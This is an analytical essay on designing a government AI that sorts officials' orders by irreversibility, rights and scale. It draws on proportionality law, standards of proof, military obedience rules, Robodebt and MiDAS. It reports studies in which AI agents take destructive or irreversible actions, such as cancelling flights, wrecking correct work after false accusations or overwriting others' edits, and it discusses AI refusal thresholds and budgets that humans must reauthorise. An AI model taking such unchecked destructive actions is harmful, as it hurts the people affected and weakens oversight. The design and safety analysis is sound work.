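Seriousness still affects how strictly judges apply the steps. The Department of Justice Canada advises that courts expect scientific or social-science evidence where it exists, but may accept logic and reason where it is inconclusive, and may not need such evidence for a minimal infringement. Courts defer more on complex social policy, where experts disagree and many interests interact, than in criminal cases, where the state alone opposes one person. They treat deference as inappropriate where a law limits the right to vote. Only something like the outbreak of war or imminent bankruptcy can justify infringing judicial independence.

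Courts have traditionally not accepted administrative convenience alone as a good enough objective. In 2004 the court did accept a "fiscal crisis", but it suggested that the whole government's financial health would have to be in danger. Under such a rule, an agency couldn't justify order D, the overnight stop on 50,000 benefits, by the staff hours it saves.

The government must also defend a measure by the purpose it had when adopting it, and cannot substitute a better one later. The guide therefore tells officials who are developing a policy to document their reasons and the alternatives they consider as they go. According to the guide, the Supreme Court of Canada has only once found that a measure passed the first three steps and failed the last, in *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016). Most of the analysis happens at the earlier steps and often concerns whether a less harmful measure would have served.

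Two restrictions on the test affect how much of it a government AI could use. First, before any weighing begins, the limit on a right must be "prescribed by law", and an internal guideline does not meet that requirement, however good its purpose. Second, since 2012 Canadian courts have reviewed individual discretionary decisions under a different framework, accepting any reasonable result that balances the right proportionately against the statute's aims. The full four steps apply mainly to legislation and binding rules, whereas many of a government AI's orders would concern single cases.

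### Alexy's weight formula

The German Federal Constitutional Court has weighed rights against public aims since its *Lüth* decision of 1958, which protected a call to boycott a film by a director who had worked for the Nazis. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to say exactly what judges do when they weigh. His *Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) compares balancing with subsumption, the more familiar process of bringing facts under a rule. Balancing starts with subsumption, because a judge must first establish that each of the conflicting norms applies.

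His basic principle, the Law of Balancing, is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. The weight formula expresses this as a fraction:

**W = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)**

The numerator covers the right: I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with it, W₁ is its abstract importance, and R₁ is how reliable the premises about the interference are. The denominator has the same quantities for the public aim, where I₂ is how badly the aim would suffer if the state did not interfere. Interference scores 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. Premises score 1 if reliable, ½ if plausible and ¼ if not evidently false. The right prevails if W is above 1, and the aim prevails if W is below 1.

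Suppose order D is meant to stop fraud. Losing a month's income is a serious interference, so I₁ is 4, and nobody doubts that it will happen, so R₁ is 1. Suppose also that letting the fraud continue would be serious, so I₂ is 4, but that the evidence against these 50,000 claimants is merely plausible, so R₂ is ½. If the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out, and W is (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 2. The right outweighs the order's purpose, so the agency should not stop the payments on this evidence. (The scores are illustrative, like the losses in the earlier examples.) If an audit made the evidence reliable, W would fall to 1. Alexy lets the political branches decide ties, so the order would then be permissible.

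Rearranging the formula gives the minimum reliability, R₂, of the premises supporting a measure. If the abstract weights are equal and the interference is certain, the state may act only if R₂ is at least I₁/I₂. For a serious aim, a light interference requires premises that are not evidently false (¼), a moderate one requires plausible premises (½), and a serious one requires reliable premises (1). Alexy's second law of balancing is that the graver the interference with a right, the more certain its premises must be. The German court had already distinguished three similar levels of strictness in review in 1979, when it upheld a law giving workers seats on company boards.

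This is the closest any of these legal models comes to the scaled design. As in the threshold formula, the result depends on a ratio, here between the harm to the right and the importance of the aim. If the interference is serious and the aim only moderate, the required reliability is 2, which is impossible, so no evidence can justify the measure.

Alexy's reliability applies to the premises behind a measure, which is different from the probability that an order is lawful. Some premises are empirical (these claimants committed fraud) and others are legal (the statute covers what they did). In later work he scored the two kinds separately and multiplied the scores. An order based on plausible facts and a plausible reading of the law then has a reliability of only ¼, which would support a light interference but not a moderate one. This seems a sensible warning to designers against checking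 the facts behind an order while assuming that the statute covers them.

Critics objected to balancing before anyone expressed it in numbers. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* reports the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's argument that balancing is irrational, deprives rights of their force, and takes judges out of the realm of right and wrong. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* presents the weight formula as part of Alexy's answer to the charge of irrationality. It also describes a different worry, associated with the jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, that judges who review statutes for proportionality take over decisions that belong to parliament.

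The numbers then drew the objection that multiplying 4 by ½ makes a contestable judgement look like a measurement. *Una vez más*, a Spanish-language essay on Alexy's formula, accepts that there is consensus about the content of the two laws of balancing but calls their mathematical expression highly open to criticism.

Alexy replies that balancing is a form of rational argument and that the numbers only show its structure. A judge who scores an interference as serious has to give reasons, and others can attack those reasons. Alexy deliberately keeps the scale crude because people can argue about whether an interference is moderate or serious, but hardly about whether it is a 2.7.

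This formula works fairly well for judges but less well for software. Suppose someone scored seriousness as 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, which sounds just as reasonable. A moderate interference in pursuit of a serious aim, on plausible premises, would go from a tie (2 ÷ 2) to a win for the right (2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3). A judge who got 1.3 would reconsider the case, but a program would refuse the order because of a choice between two scales that nobody had debated. Anyone who builds such a formula into a government AI should at least run the alternative scales and refer to a person any order whose outcome changes.

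### Standards of proof that rise with the interest

American courts mostly use three standards of proof. Under the preponderance standard, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not. The "clear and convincing evidence" standard is stricter, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which criminal convictions require, is the strictest. The Supreme Court has matched these standards to what a person stands to lose, and has separately considered how much procedure the person should get before losing it.

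*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned procedure, and its facts are close to those of order B. The government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Court set out three considerations: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of more procedure, and the government's interest, including cost. This is nearly the check formula in words, since more procedure is worth having when the errors it prevents matter more than its cost.

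The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability decisions rested largely on routine medical reports, that he could have a full hearing afterwards, and that he would receive back pay if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because people who qualify for welfare have nothing else to live on. So whether order B needs a hearing first depends on which benefit it stops. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in Eldridge's case, pointed out that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. Back pay does not undo those losses, which is a reason to be cautious about classing a payment as reversible because the agency can pay it later.

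The parties also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% of all the agency's decisions, including those nobody contested, to 58.6% of those that people appealed through to a hearing. An agency that estimates p for a class of orders from its own appeal records will run into the same problem.

When the Supreme Court has set the standard of proof itself, it has required stronger proof for graver losses. Congress had not set a standard for deportation hearings, so the Court did in *Woodby v. INS* (1966). It held that the government must prove the facts that make a person deportable by "clear, unequivocal, and convincing" evidence, because deportation can cut residents off from the lives they have built in the country.

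*Addington v. Texas* (1979) explains the reasoning most fully. Frank Addington's mother had asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court rejected the preponderance standard because it divides the risk of error about equally between the two sides, and a person wrongly confined suffers much more than the state does from a wrongful release. The Court gave no figure for "clear and convincing" evidence, but a threshold of about 75% would imply that wrongful commitment is about three times as bad as wrongful release.

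The Court also declined to require the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Psychiatric diagnosis is uncertain enough that a state might never be able to prove dangerousness to that standard, and failing to treat a seriously ill person also harms that person. The Court added that doctors and relatives would have later chances to correct a mistaken commitment. All three points apply to the scaled design. A standard that no honest official can meet amounts to a ban, wrongful refusal harms people, and the chance of later correction is a reason to demand somewhat less proof.

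That chance is missing in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), in which New York had permanently ended a couple's rights over their children on a preponderance of the evidence. The Court voted five to four to require at least clear and convincing evidence. Its comparison of the two possible mistakes is about as close as a court gets to quasi-option value: a state that wrongly loses can gather better evidence and try again, while parents who wrongly lose are deprived of their children for good. The dissenters thought this undervalued the child, who may spend more years without a settled home while the state tries again. In the terms used earlier, they thought the majority had set Lr too low.

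Like the presumption of regularity, all of these standards apply to questions of fact, not to what a statute allows. Demanding more evidence as the stakes rise therefore has good legal support when a government AI is assessing whether a claimant committed fraud, but much weaker support when it is assessing whether the law allows the agency to stop payments.

### The soldier's rule

Soldiers cannot wait for a court, and American military law gives them a blunter rule. Ghiotto (2024), in *(Un)lawful Orders*, explains that under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rulebook for military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and the subordinate disobeys at his own peril. The inference does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. At trial, a military judge decides whether the order was lawful, as a question of law.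 In a 2006 case, a soldier who had refused the anthrax vaccine argued on appeal that the order to take it was unlawful. He lost, and his sentence of thirty days' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge stood.

A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The leading case is that of Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley said he had been following his captain's orders, but a court-martial convicted him of murdering 22 people. On appeal, the military court held that even the most ignorant person in the army must be presumed to know that he could not kill infants and unresisting civilians.

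In international law, Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, similarly allows a defence of superior orders only if the person had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The article always treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. Whether any other order is manifestly unlawful, including an order to commit a war crime, depends on the circumstances.

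Under these rules, refusal depends on how obvious the illegality is. The gravity of the crime matters mainly because the most obvious crimes tend to be the worst. An American court in 1867 described "a wide middle ground" between plainly lawful and palpably unlawful orders. There, whether an order is lawful may depend on facts that the subordinate doesn't know. Ghiotto gives the example of an order to attack a hospital, which would shock most people, but the commander may say that enemy fighters are in the basement. The legal scholar Mark Osiel, whom Ghiotto quotes, concludes that an act is not manifestly illegal if one has to visit a library to discover that it is wrong.

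A soldier in that middle ground may think an order is 60% likely to be unlawful. If she refuses and is wrong, she can face up to five years' confinement in peacetime for wilfully disobeying a superior officer. Military law excuses her if she obeys and the order turns out to be unlawful but not obviously so. Fear of punishment alone therefore favours obedience across the whole range of doubtful orders. Obeying is riskier if a civilian court tries her, since she may find it harder to raise the defence there.

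Ghiotto mainly argues that service members lack the tools to tell a lawful order from an unlawful one. He tests this argument on a hypothetical president who orders a special-forces unit to kill a political rival. The order would probably come with a legal justification. The president could invoke the Insurrection Act, a broad power to use troops at home, and attach a supporting opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. These steps would give the order what Ghiotto calls a "gloss of lawfulness", and each commander in the chain would have to see through it, probably in a hurry.

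An officer could rely on her own judgement or consult a judge advocate (a military lawyer), but Ghiotto doubts that either would help enough. Officers have little legal training, and the formula is vague. He found that other decisions had cited Calley's case only 42 times since 1973, and that none had relied on it to decide whether an order was manifestly illegal. He says judge advocates often lack the full facts, depend on the command for their careers, and have moved from giving semi-independent advice towards finding legal support for what commanders want. The Pentagon disagrees. Asked about safeguards against a president misusing the military, its spokesman pointed to officers' training in legal and ethical responsibilities and to the lawyers who advise senior leaders.

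Ghiotto's argument about incentives and vagueness is strong, but some of his evidence about competence is less direct. A judge advocate on active duty for twelve years, he describes how commanders mishandled sexual-assault cases, and how the killing of 24 Iraqi civilians at Haditha in 2005 led to a single conviction, for negligent dereliction of duty. Those cases show officers prosecuting badly, which is a different task from recognising an unlawful order when they receive one. He also acknowledges counterexamples, such as Defense Secretary James Mattis ignoring some of President Trump's instructions during his first term. Still, the gloss of lawfulness is a real problem for any subordinate who judges orders by their paperwork, and more paperwork will not solve it if the person giving the order also controls the lawyers.

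### What does not carry over

When a court finds evidence clear and convincing, an opposing party has usually had the chance to challenge it. The Santoskys could contest the state's account of their family, and Addington's lawyer could cross-examine the psychiatrists. A government AI usually receives only the official's account, so a designer who copies a legal standard by name will get weaker protection than the courts intended.

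Courts usually have time as well. Even a judge considering a preliminary injunction, under the formula discussed earlier, can usually hear both sides and keep the situation from changing in the meantime. Order E allows only ten minutes. Soldiers also have little time and no opposing party to argue against an order, so military law requires them to refuse only orders that are obviously illegal. That standard suits the speed of combat, but it suits order C poorly because the old case records will still be there next week.

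Finally, courts have authority to settle the matter. When the Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge, the government could lawfully go on stopping benefits without a prior hearing, whether or not the justices had reasoned well. A government AI's refusal binds nobody, and the official can send the same order to a human clerk. Judicial deference is also partly about who ought to decide. Courts review business regulation leniently because they think legislatures should make those choices, so their leniency is weak evidence that such laws are likely to be valid. A designer who infers from the lenient tier that routine orders are nearly always lawful would be relying on an estimate that no court has made.

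## Sorting orders by irreversibility, rights and scale

American courts choose a level of scrutiny before they look at the government's evidence, and a government AI needs a similar first step. Before judging whether an order is lawful, the system should assign it to a tier, a class of orders that all face the same evidence requirement. It should choose the tier based only on what the action would do: which records or payments it would change, whom it would affect, and whether anyone could reverse it. The system should consider the official's rank and reasons only after choosing the tier. Otherwise, a persuasive official could get an order placed in the lenient tier, where the system wouldn't look for evidence against the official's account.

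A sorting rule is useful because models don't reliably judge for themselves when to be careful. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, one task contained a reason to stop, such as contradictory instructions. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while acting at random would have achieved at most 25%. The models were no more careful when a task would change something, such as deleting a file. On average, they held back correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Newer models may do better, but a sorting rule outside the model doesn't depend on that improvement.

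External rules seem to help. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake.

A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut over-correction by about 72%. A written instruction requiring similar evidence cut it by about 69%, so most of the gain may come from requiring evidence rather than from blocking the action. The second confirmation is the weak part of the gate for a government AI, because the official who gave the order is also the one who confirms it.

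### Undone in law and undone in fact

An order that is reversible in principle may never be reversed in practice. In the Supreme Court case *Nken v. Holder* (2009), Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian who had sought asylum, asked to stay in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation. The justices held that judges should decide such requests by the traditional factors, which include the harm to the person asking. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Court did not regard removal as "categorically irreparable". Deported people can pursue their cases from abroad, and the government can help those who win to return.

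That reasoning relied partly on the government's account of how it helped people return. *Nken v. Holder*, a web page by the National Immigrant Justice Center, reports that a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, read internal government emails and found that the Court might have relied on a distorted or inaccurate account. It adds that the Solicitor General's office, which represents the government before the Court, eventually wrote to explain, and that the government adopted a return policy years after claiming to have one. In 2012 the Center and other groups asked the Court to remove the claim from its opinion. A later report from NYU Law calls the policy inadequate and presents documents indicating that officials knew of its deficiencies while still assuring courts that it made pauses in deportation unnecessary.

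The Abrego Garcia case shows how hard it can be to return someone even when the government admits that the removal was wrong. On March 15, 2025, the United States sent Kilmar Armando Abrego Garcia to a high-security prison in El Salvador. According to the Supreme Court's *Noem v. Abrego Garcia* (2025), the government acknowledged that he was subject to an order forbidding his removal to that country. It called the removal an "administrative error", according to the news site SCOTUSblog. On April 10 the justices, with no recorded dissent, let a judge require the government to "facilitate" his release. He came back in June, nearly twelve weeks after his removal, and then faced criminal charges. The mistake was legally reversible from the first day, but reversing it required a foreign government's cooperation, and no court could undo the weeks he had spent in prison.

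Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out conditions for exact restoration that explain the gap. They were writing about software, but the conditions carry over well:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever acted can restore it without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Abrego Garcia's removal failed the second condition because another government was holding him. A wrongly stopped benefit fails the third condition once the recipient's landlord acts on the unpaid rent.

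Their experiments complicate the case of order C, the permanent deletion of case records. When someone had edited a file after the agent's change, restoring the old copy erased the later work in every test. An agency that restored its case files from a three-week-old backup could lose three weeks of decisions. A procedure that merged the versions kept later edits to other paragraphs but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. The 60-day backup suggested earlier would therefore reduce the loss from a wrongful deletion only if staff could restore the deleted files without overwriting newer ones. The agency should test this before relying on the backup.

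A designer can put factual reversibility into the loss from wrongful compliance directly. Let h be the harm per week until someone repairs the mistake, t the number of weeks the repair takes, q the probability that it ever happens, and F the loss if it never does. A rough estimate is:

**Lc = h × t + (1 − q) × F**

Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly stopping one benefit does 2 units of harm a week, that an appeal takes six weeks (t = 6), that nine in ten of those wronged get their money back (q = 0.9), and that F is 100. Lc is then (2 × 6) + (0.1 × 100) = 22. Someone who looked only at the legal right to back pay would set t at 0 and q at 1, and conclude that the mistake did no harm. Past cases are a better source for t and q, because they show how many people who won their appeals got back what they lost, and how long it took.

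### Teaching software what it cannot undo

Machine-learning researchers studied reversibility before AI agents worked in offices. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared the states of the world that an agent can still reach with those it could have reached by doing nothing. In its simplest form, their penalty is the average, over all possible states s, of:

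**max(R₀(s) − R(s), 0)**

R(s) measures how easily the agent can reach state s from its current state, and R₀(s) measures how easily it could have reached s if it had not acted. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state with an intact vase, so its penalty rises, whereas an agent that moves the vase can move it back. The simple version counts all states equally, so it can't represent that a court file matters more than a vase. It also requires a list of every possible state, which nobody can write for a welfare office.

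In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) avoided the list by training a network to predict which of two observations came first. If the network is nearly always right, the change between them probably runs one way only, as when a vase breaks. If it does no better than chance, the change is probably reversible. An agency could apply the idea to its own records. If stopped benefits hardly ever restart, stopping them would look irreversible, even if the rules allow appeals. The low rate might also mean that most of the stops were correct, so someone would have to check.

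Current proposals for AI agents mostly use declared classes instead. Waghmare and Sufi label each software tool in advance, and their rules can change the label depending on how the agent uses the tool. An action's most serious effect determines its class, and unrecognised actions go in the strictest class. The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy | Government example |
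|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the system changes | Act | Read a claimant's file |
| Restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify | Edit a private draft with a saved copy |
| Compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Cancel a room booking for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Repair needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Suspend a clinic's access to prescriptions |
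| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate the effect | Never act alone | Publish a patient's diagnosis |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similar four-way division and adds a proposition about actions that can be compensated for but not undone. Once the agent has taken such an action, no planning can avoid the need to compensate for it. The remedy is to change the tools beforehand, for example by making actions reversible by default or putting the irreversible step last.

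The labels are less settled than the table suggests. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed a sample of tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the existing labels for 75 of 148 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. This one review doesn't establish which set was right, but it suggests that agencies using the same class names could sort the same order differently.

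### How often agents do things they cannot undo

Irreversible actions appear to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (individual steps in which a model uses software) from its customers' traffic. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where earlier versions are usually saved. Of the 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi catalogued, 115 (21.5%) were labelled irreversible. The two figures are compatible because the first counts uses and the second counts tools, and agents spend most of their time reading and editing. A government AI with powers to pay, delete and disconnect could have a much higher share of irreversible actions than 0.8%.

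Even at 0.8%, a 500-step job would include about four irreversible steps. Anthropic also judged each call separately and could not reconstruct how calls combined into longer sequences, so its figure does not count reversible steps that together do lasting harm.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make mistakes with irreversible actions. They asked agents to take an action such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight when two records matched the name. When the search showed one record but reported a total of two, 36 earlier agents acted in 54% of runs. When it listed both records, they acted in 20%. Three of the newest models never acted in either case, but when the search returned only the first record, with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

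Better models had solved the problem they could see, but neither they nor a careful clerk with the same search tool could solve the one it hid. An order to stop the benefit of "Maria Gonzalez" may be lawful for one woman with that name and disastrous for another. A sorting rule that looks only at the requested action will miss the difference unless the agency's software lists every match.

Newer models aren't always more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which a model must finish a task without overwriting someone else's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5, although the two tied at 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. The test includes deliberate conflicts, so these scores are not error rates for ordinary work. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI says that it is significantly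 less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests. An agency can't assume that every upgrade will be more careful, so it should rerun such tests with each new model.

### Which rights, how badly and how probably

An order that is easy to reverse, such as one to hold someone in a cell overnight, can still deserve care because of what it does to the person in the meantime. When sorting orders, the system should ask only whether an order interferes with a protected interest and leave justification for later, much as Canadian courts first ask whether the state has limited a right and then whether the limit is justified.

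A list of rights copied from American strict scrutiny would leave out most welfare payments, because strict scrutiny covers only a few fundamental rights and suspect classifications. It would still catch discrimination that a list of practical harms might miss. For example, an order to postpone inspections only at restaurants whose owners belong to one ethnic group does little to any one restaurant, but it should rank higher because of how the restaurants were selected.

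The next factors are the probability of harm and its severity, which the European Union's AI Act combines to define risk. That definition is a sensible starting point. The probability that carrying out an order will harm someone is different from p, the probability that the order is unlawful. For example, a lawful eviction will almost certainly harm the tenant, and an unlawful change to an inspection rota may harm nobody.

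Governments have already drawn up official risk categories. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on civil rights and privacy, access to housing, credit and government services, health, critical infrastructure and strategic assets. Agencies had until April 2026 to introduce minimum safeguards, including an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal, although their chief AI officers can waive them.

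The AI Act instead lists high-risk uses, including policing, migration, the courts, critical infrastructure, and decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from August 2, 2028.

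Both schemes classify an AI system by its use, whereas the scaled design sorts individual orders. A system that manages benefits would be high-risk under the European list whether it was correcting a misspelt address or stopping 50,000 payments. A records system might not be on the list, even though order C is among the most destructive of the five. The American definition has a different gap. If a human official decides to stop a benefit and a government AI carries out the decision, a lawyer could argue that the AI's output was not a principal basis for it. The categories are a useful minimum, but somebody still has to sort the orders within them.

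The AI Act comes closer to the scaled design in its rules for adding uses to the list. The European Commission must consider, among other factors, how many people a harm could reach and how easily it could be corrected or reversed. Under the Act, outcomes with an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. *Nken* took nearly the opposite approach, treating the possibility of a later remedy as a reason not to presume irreparable harm. The European presumption is safer for sorting orders because a needless check on a reversible order usually does little harm.

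### When small harms arrive together

Scale means how many people an order reaches, and how quickly. It lowers the threshold only if wrongful compliance becomes relatively worse as the numbers grow, which it does partly because offices can repair only a limited amount of harm.

In the benefit example, one wrongly stopped benefit causes a loss of 22. If the agency wrongly stops 50,000 benefits and can correct 500 cases a week, the last person waits 100 weeks and the average wait is about 50. The average loss per person then rises to 2 × 50 + 10 = 110, five times as much, even if q stays the same. But q would probably fall, because some people give up, move house or die while they wait. Many reversible harms can therefore add up to an irreversible one. An agency might clear the queue faster with a program that restores every payment at once, but only after someone has accepted that the whole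 batch was wrong.

Michigan's handling of unemployment benefits fits this account. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claims with employers' records and could issue fraud accusations without a human decision. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so people appeared to have earned wages in weeks when they had earned none. Not answering the system's questionnaire also counted as grounds for finding fraud, although many claimants never saw the questionnaire. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount, and the state collected by taking tax refunds and wages.

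The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, and about 93% did not involve fraud. Estimates of the total number of people wrongly accused, including in cases that staff partly handled, reach about 40,000. Fully automated findings ended in 2015, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that the claimants could seek damages for violations of the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

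Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015, a welfare scheme now known as Robodebt compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no payslips, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then spent six months on benefits would seem to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, and would receive a demand for repayment.

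In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully raised at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money, so no single error rate describes the sums, but the legal error was the same throughout because averaged income was not a sufficient basis for a debt. The government conceded this in one test case in November 2019 and announced refunds in May 2020. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

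The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had killed themselves after the authorities pursued them for debts. Each demand was legally reversible, since the recipient could dispute it, and a designer rating the demands one by one would probably have called them routine.

Neither program was an AI agent like today's, but a government AI likewise applies one instruction everywhere, because all its copies have the same parameters. Random variation in the copies' wording doesn't make them independent judges.

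Suppose that 50,000 cases each have a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the number of people who suffer will usually be close to 500. If one model decides every case and has a 1% chance of misreading the rule that governs them, either nobody suffers or, with a 1% chance, all 50,000 people do. The expected number of mistakes is 500 either way. But an office that corrects 500 cases a week would need one week to correct 500 mistakes and almost two years to correct 50,000. The expected total waiting time is about 250 person-weeks with independent errors and 25,000 with shared ones.

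Using models from several suppliers would help less than one might expect, because different models can misread the same order. On 16 of the 263 pairs in Liu and colleagues' test, nearly every model completed the ordinary task, but at most one recognised the reason to stop in the other version. A trial run would probably protect people better. If the agency stops 50 people's benefits first and waits for complaints, a shared misreading should show up before it affects the other 49,950.

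### The five orders, sorted

Placing the invented orders in tiers requires a rule for combining the three measures. Averaging them would let a small number of victims offset a permanent loss. It seems better to place each order by its highest rating, as Waghmare and Sufi do for multiple effects, and to move it up if it rates medium on all three.

| Order | Irreversibility | Rights | Scale | Tier |
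|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reschedule 200 inspections | Low: a new schedule undoes it | Low: nobody loses an entitlement | Low: 200 businesses and a short delay | Routine |
| B: stop one benefit during an appeal | Medium: back pay restores the money, but not a lost home | Medium: livelihood and a pending appeal | Low: one household | Middle |
| C: permanently delete case records | High, unless a tested backup exists | Unknown: the files may be someone's only proof | Unknown: everyone named in the files | Strictest |
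| D: stop 50,000 benefits tonight | High in fact, although each payment is reversible in law | Medium for each person, as in B | High: 50,000 people at once | Strictest |
| E: cut off a network attacking hospitals | Mixed: staff can reconnect it, but patients may die either way | High for patients and for the network's users | High: unknown numbers on both sides | Strictest |

The ratings are judgements, and some depend on facts missing from the order. Order B moves up if the benefit is the claimant's only income, and Order A does if one of the restaurants is already making people ill.

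The three measures cover the harm of wrongly complying with an order but not the harm of wrongly refusing it. Orders C and E therefore belong in the same tier, although their thresholds in the earlier example were about 1% and 50%. A designer needs to add a fourth measure, the harm of refusing or waiting, or the strictest tier will mix orders that can safely wait with orders that can't. Adding it gives officials a motive to falsely claim an emergency, so the system can't simply accept their estimate of that harm.

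### One large action, many small orders

The main weakness of any tier system is that an official can split a large order into smaller ones. Suppose the strictest tier covers orders that affect 1,000 people or more. An official who wants to stop benefits for 50,000 people can send 56 orders, each honestly described and each below the threshold because it covers fewer than 900 people. This can happen even if the official doesn't intend to evade the rule, since many offices already work in batches.

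American banking law already deals with the same trick. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add together several transactions by or for one person on the same day if they know of them. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A government AI could likewise sort each order by the running total it would produce. If orders had already affected 950 people this month, an order affecting another 60 would bring the total to 1,010 and go into the strictest tier.

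*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military AI agents, scores each action's irreversibility from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for transmitting a weapons release. The agent works within an "irreversibility budget", and once its actions have used up the budget, a human must authorise it again. Commanders set the budget for each mission, and procurement agencies verify that nobody can bypass it. Civilian agencies could adopt this directly, though they should keep a separate count of the people affected. If the budget adds up the scores, a hundred actions scored at 0.01 use as much of it as one fully irreversible action. That may be far too strict for a hundred minor edits, or too lenient when a hundred families lose a month's rent.

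The designer must also decide which orders to count together. Counting by official misses a pattern if two officials share the work. Counting by legal basis or type of action catches it, but also adds up thousands of unrelated decisions that an office properly makes every month. An agency that normally stops 4,000 benefits a month could set the alarm to respond to an unusual increase, although an official could gradually raise the normal level. A cap of 1,000 people in 30 days still lets someone reach 50,000 in about four years. The delay is still useful, because appeals and news reports would probably expose the pattern long before then.

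Copies need a shared counter as well. If 50 copies each read a total of 990 and add ten people, each will calculate a new total of 1,000, but the actual total will be 1,490. To prevent this, each copy must reserve its share of the limit before acting, and the counter must process reservations one at a time.

Some evidence suggests that a rule that takes earlier actions into account need not interrupt ordinary work much more than a simpler one. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treated sending data out as irreversible if the agent had already read data in the same session, unless the destination was on an approved list. Across 1,209 recorded harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for a simpler rule that required approval before any change. It also stopped the relevant action in all 29 attacks they could analyse, while the simpler rule stopped 18. However,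 the 29 attacks were a selected group, all the runs came from one older model, and the entire improvement depended on treating visits to web pages as a possible leak. A more important limitation for split orders is that the rule tracked actions only within a single session, so an official could start a new session for each batch.

The agency will probably have to keep the longer record itself. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to connect separate requests from its customers into sessions, so a supplier in that position could not count split orders. The agency would need to log each order, the action taken, the people affected and the date, and keep the log for at least the length of the window. Storing the log costs little, but getting several departments to describe their orders in the same way is likely to cost much more.

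The log also creates a privacy problem, because a central list of everyone whose benefits, licences or housing support the state has affected would be valuable to a thief or to an official looking for vulnerable people. To enforce the 1,000-person limit, the system could keep daily totals without names, but it would then count one person affected ten times as ten people. Replacing names with codes solves the double counting, but whoever holds the key can turn the codes back into names. The agency could give the key to an auditor and delete the entries when the window closes.

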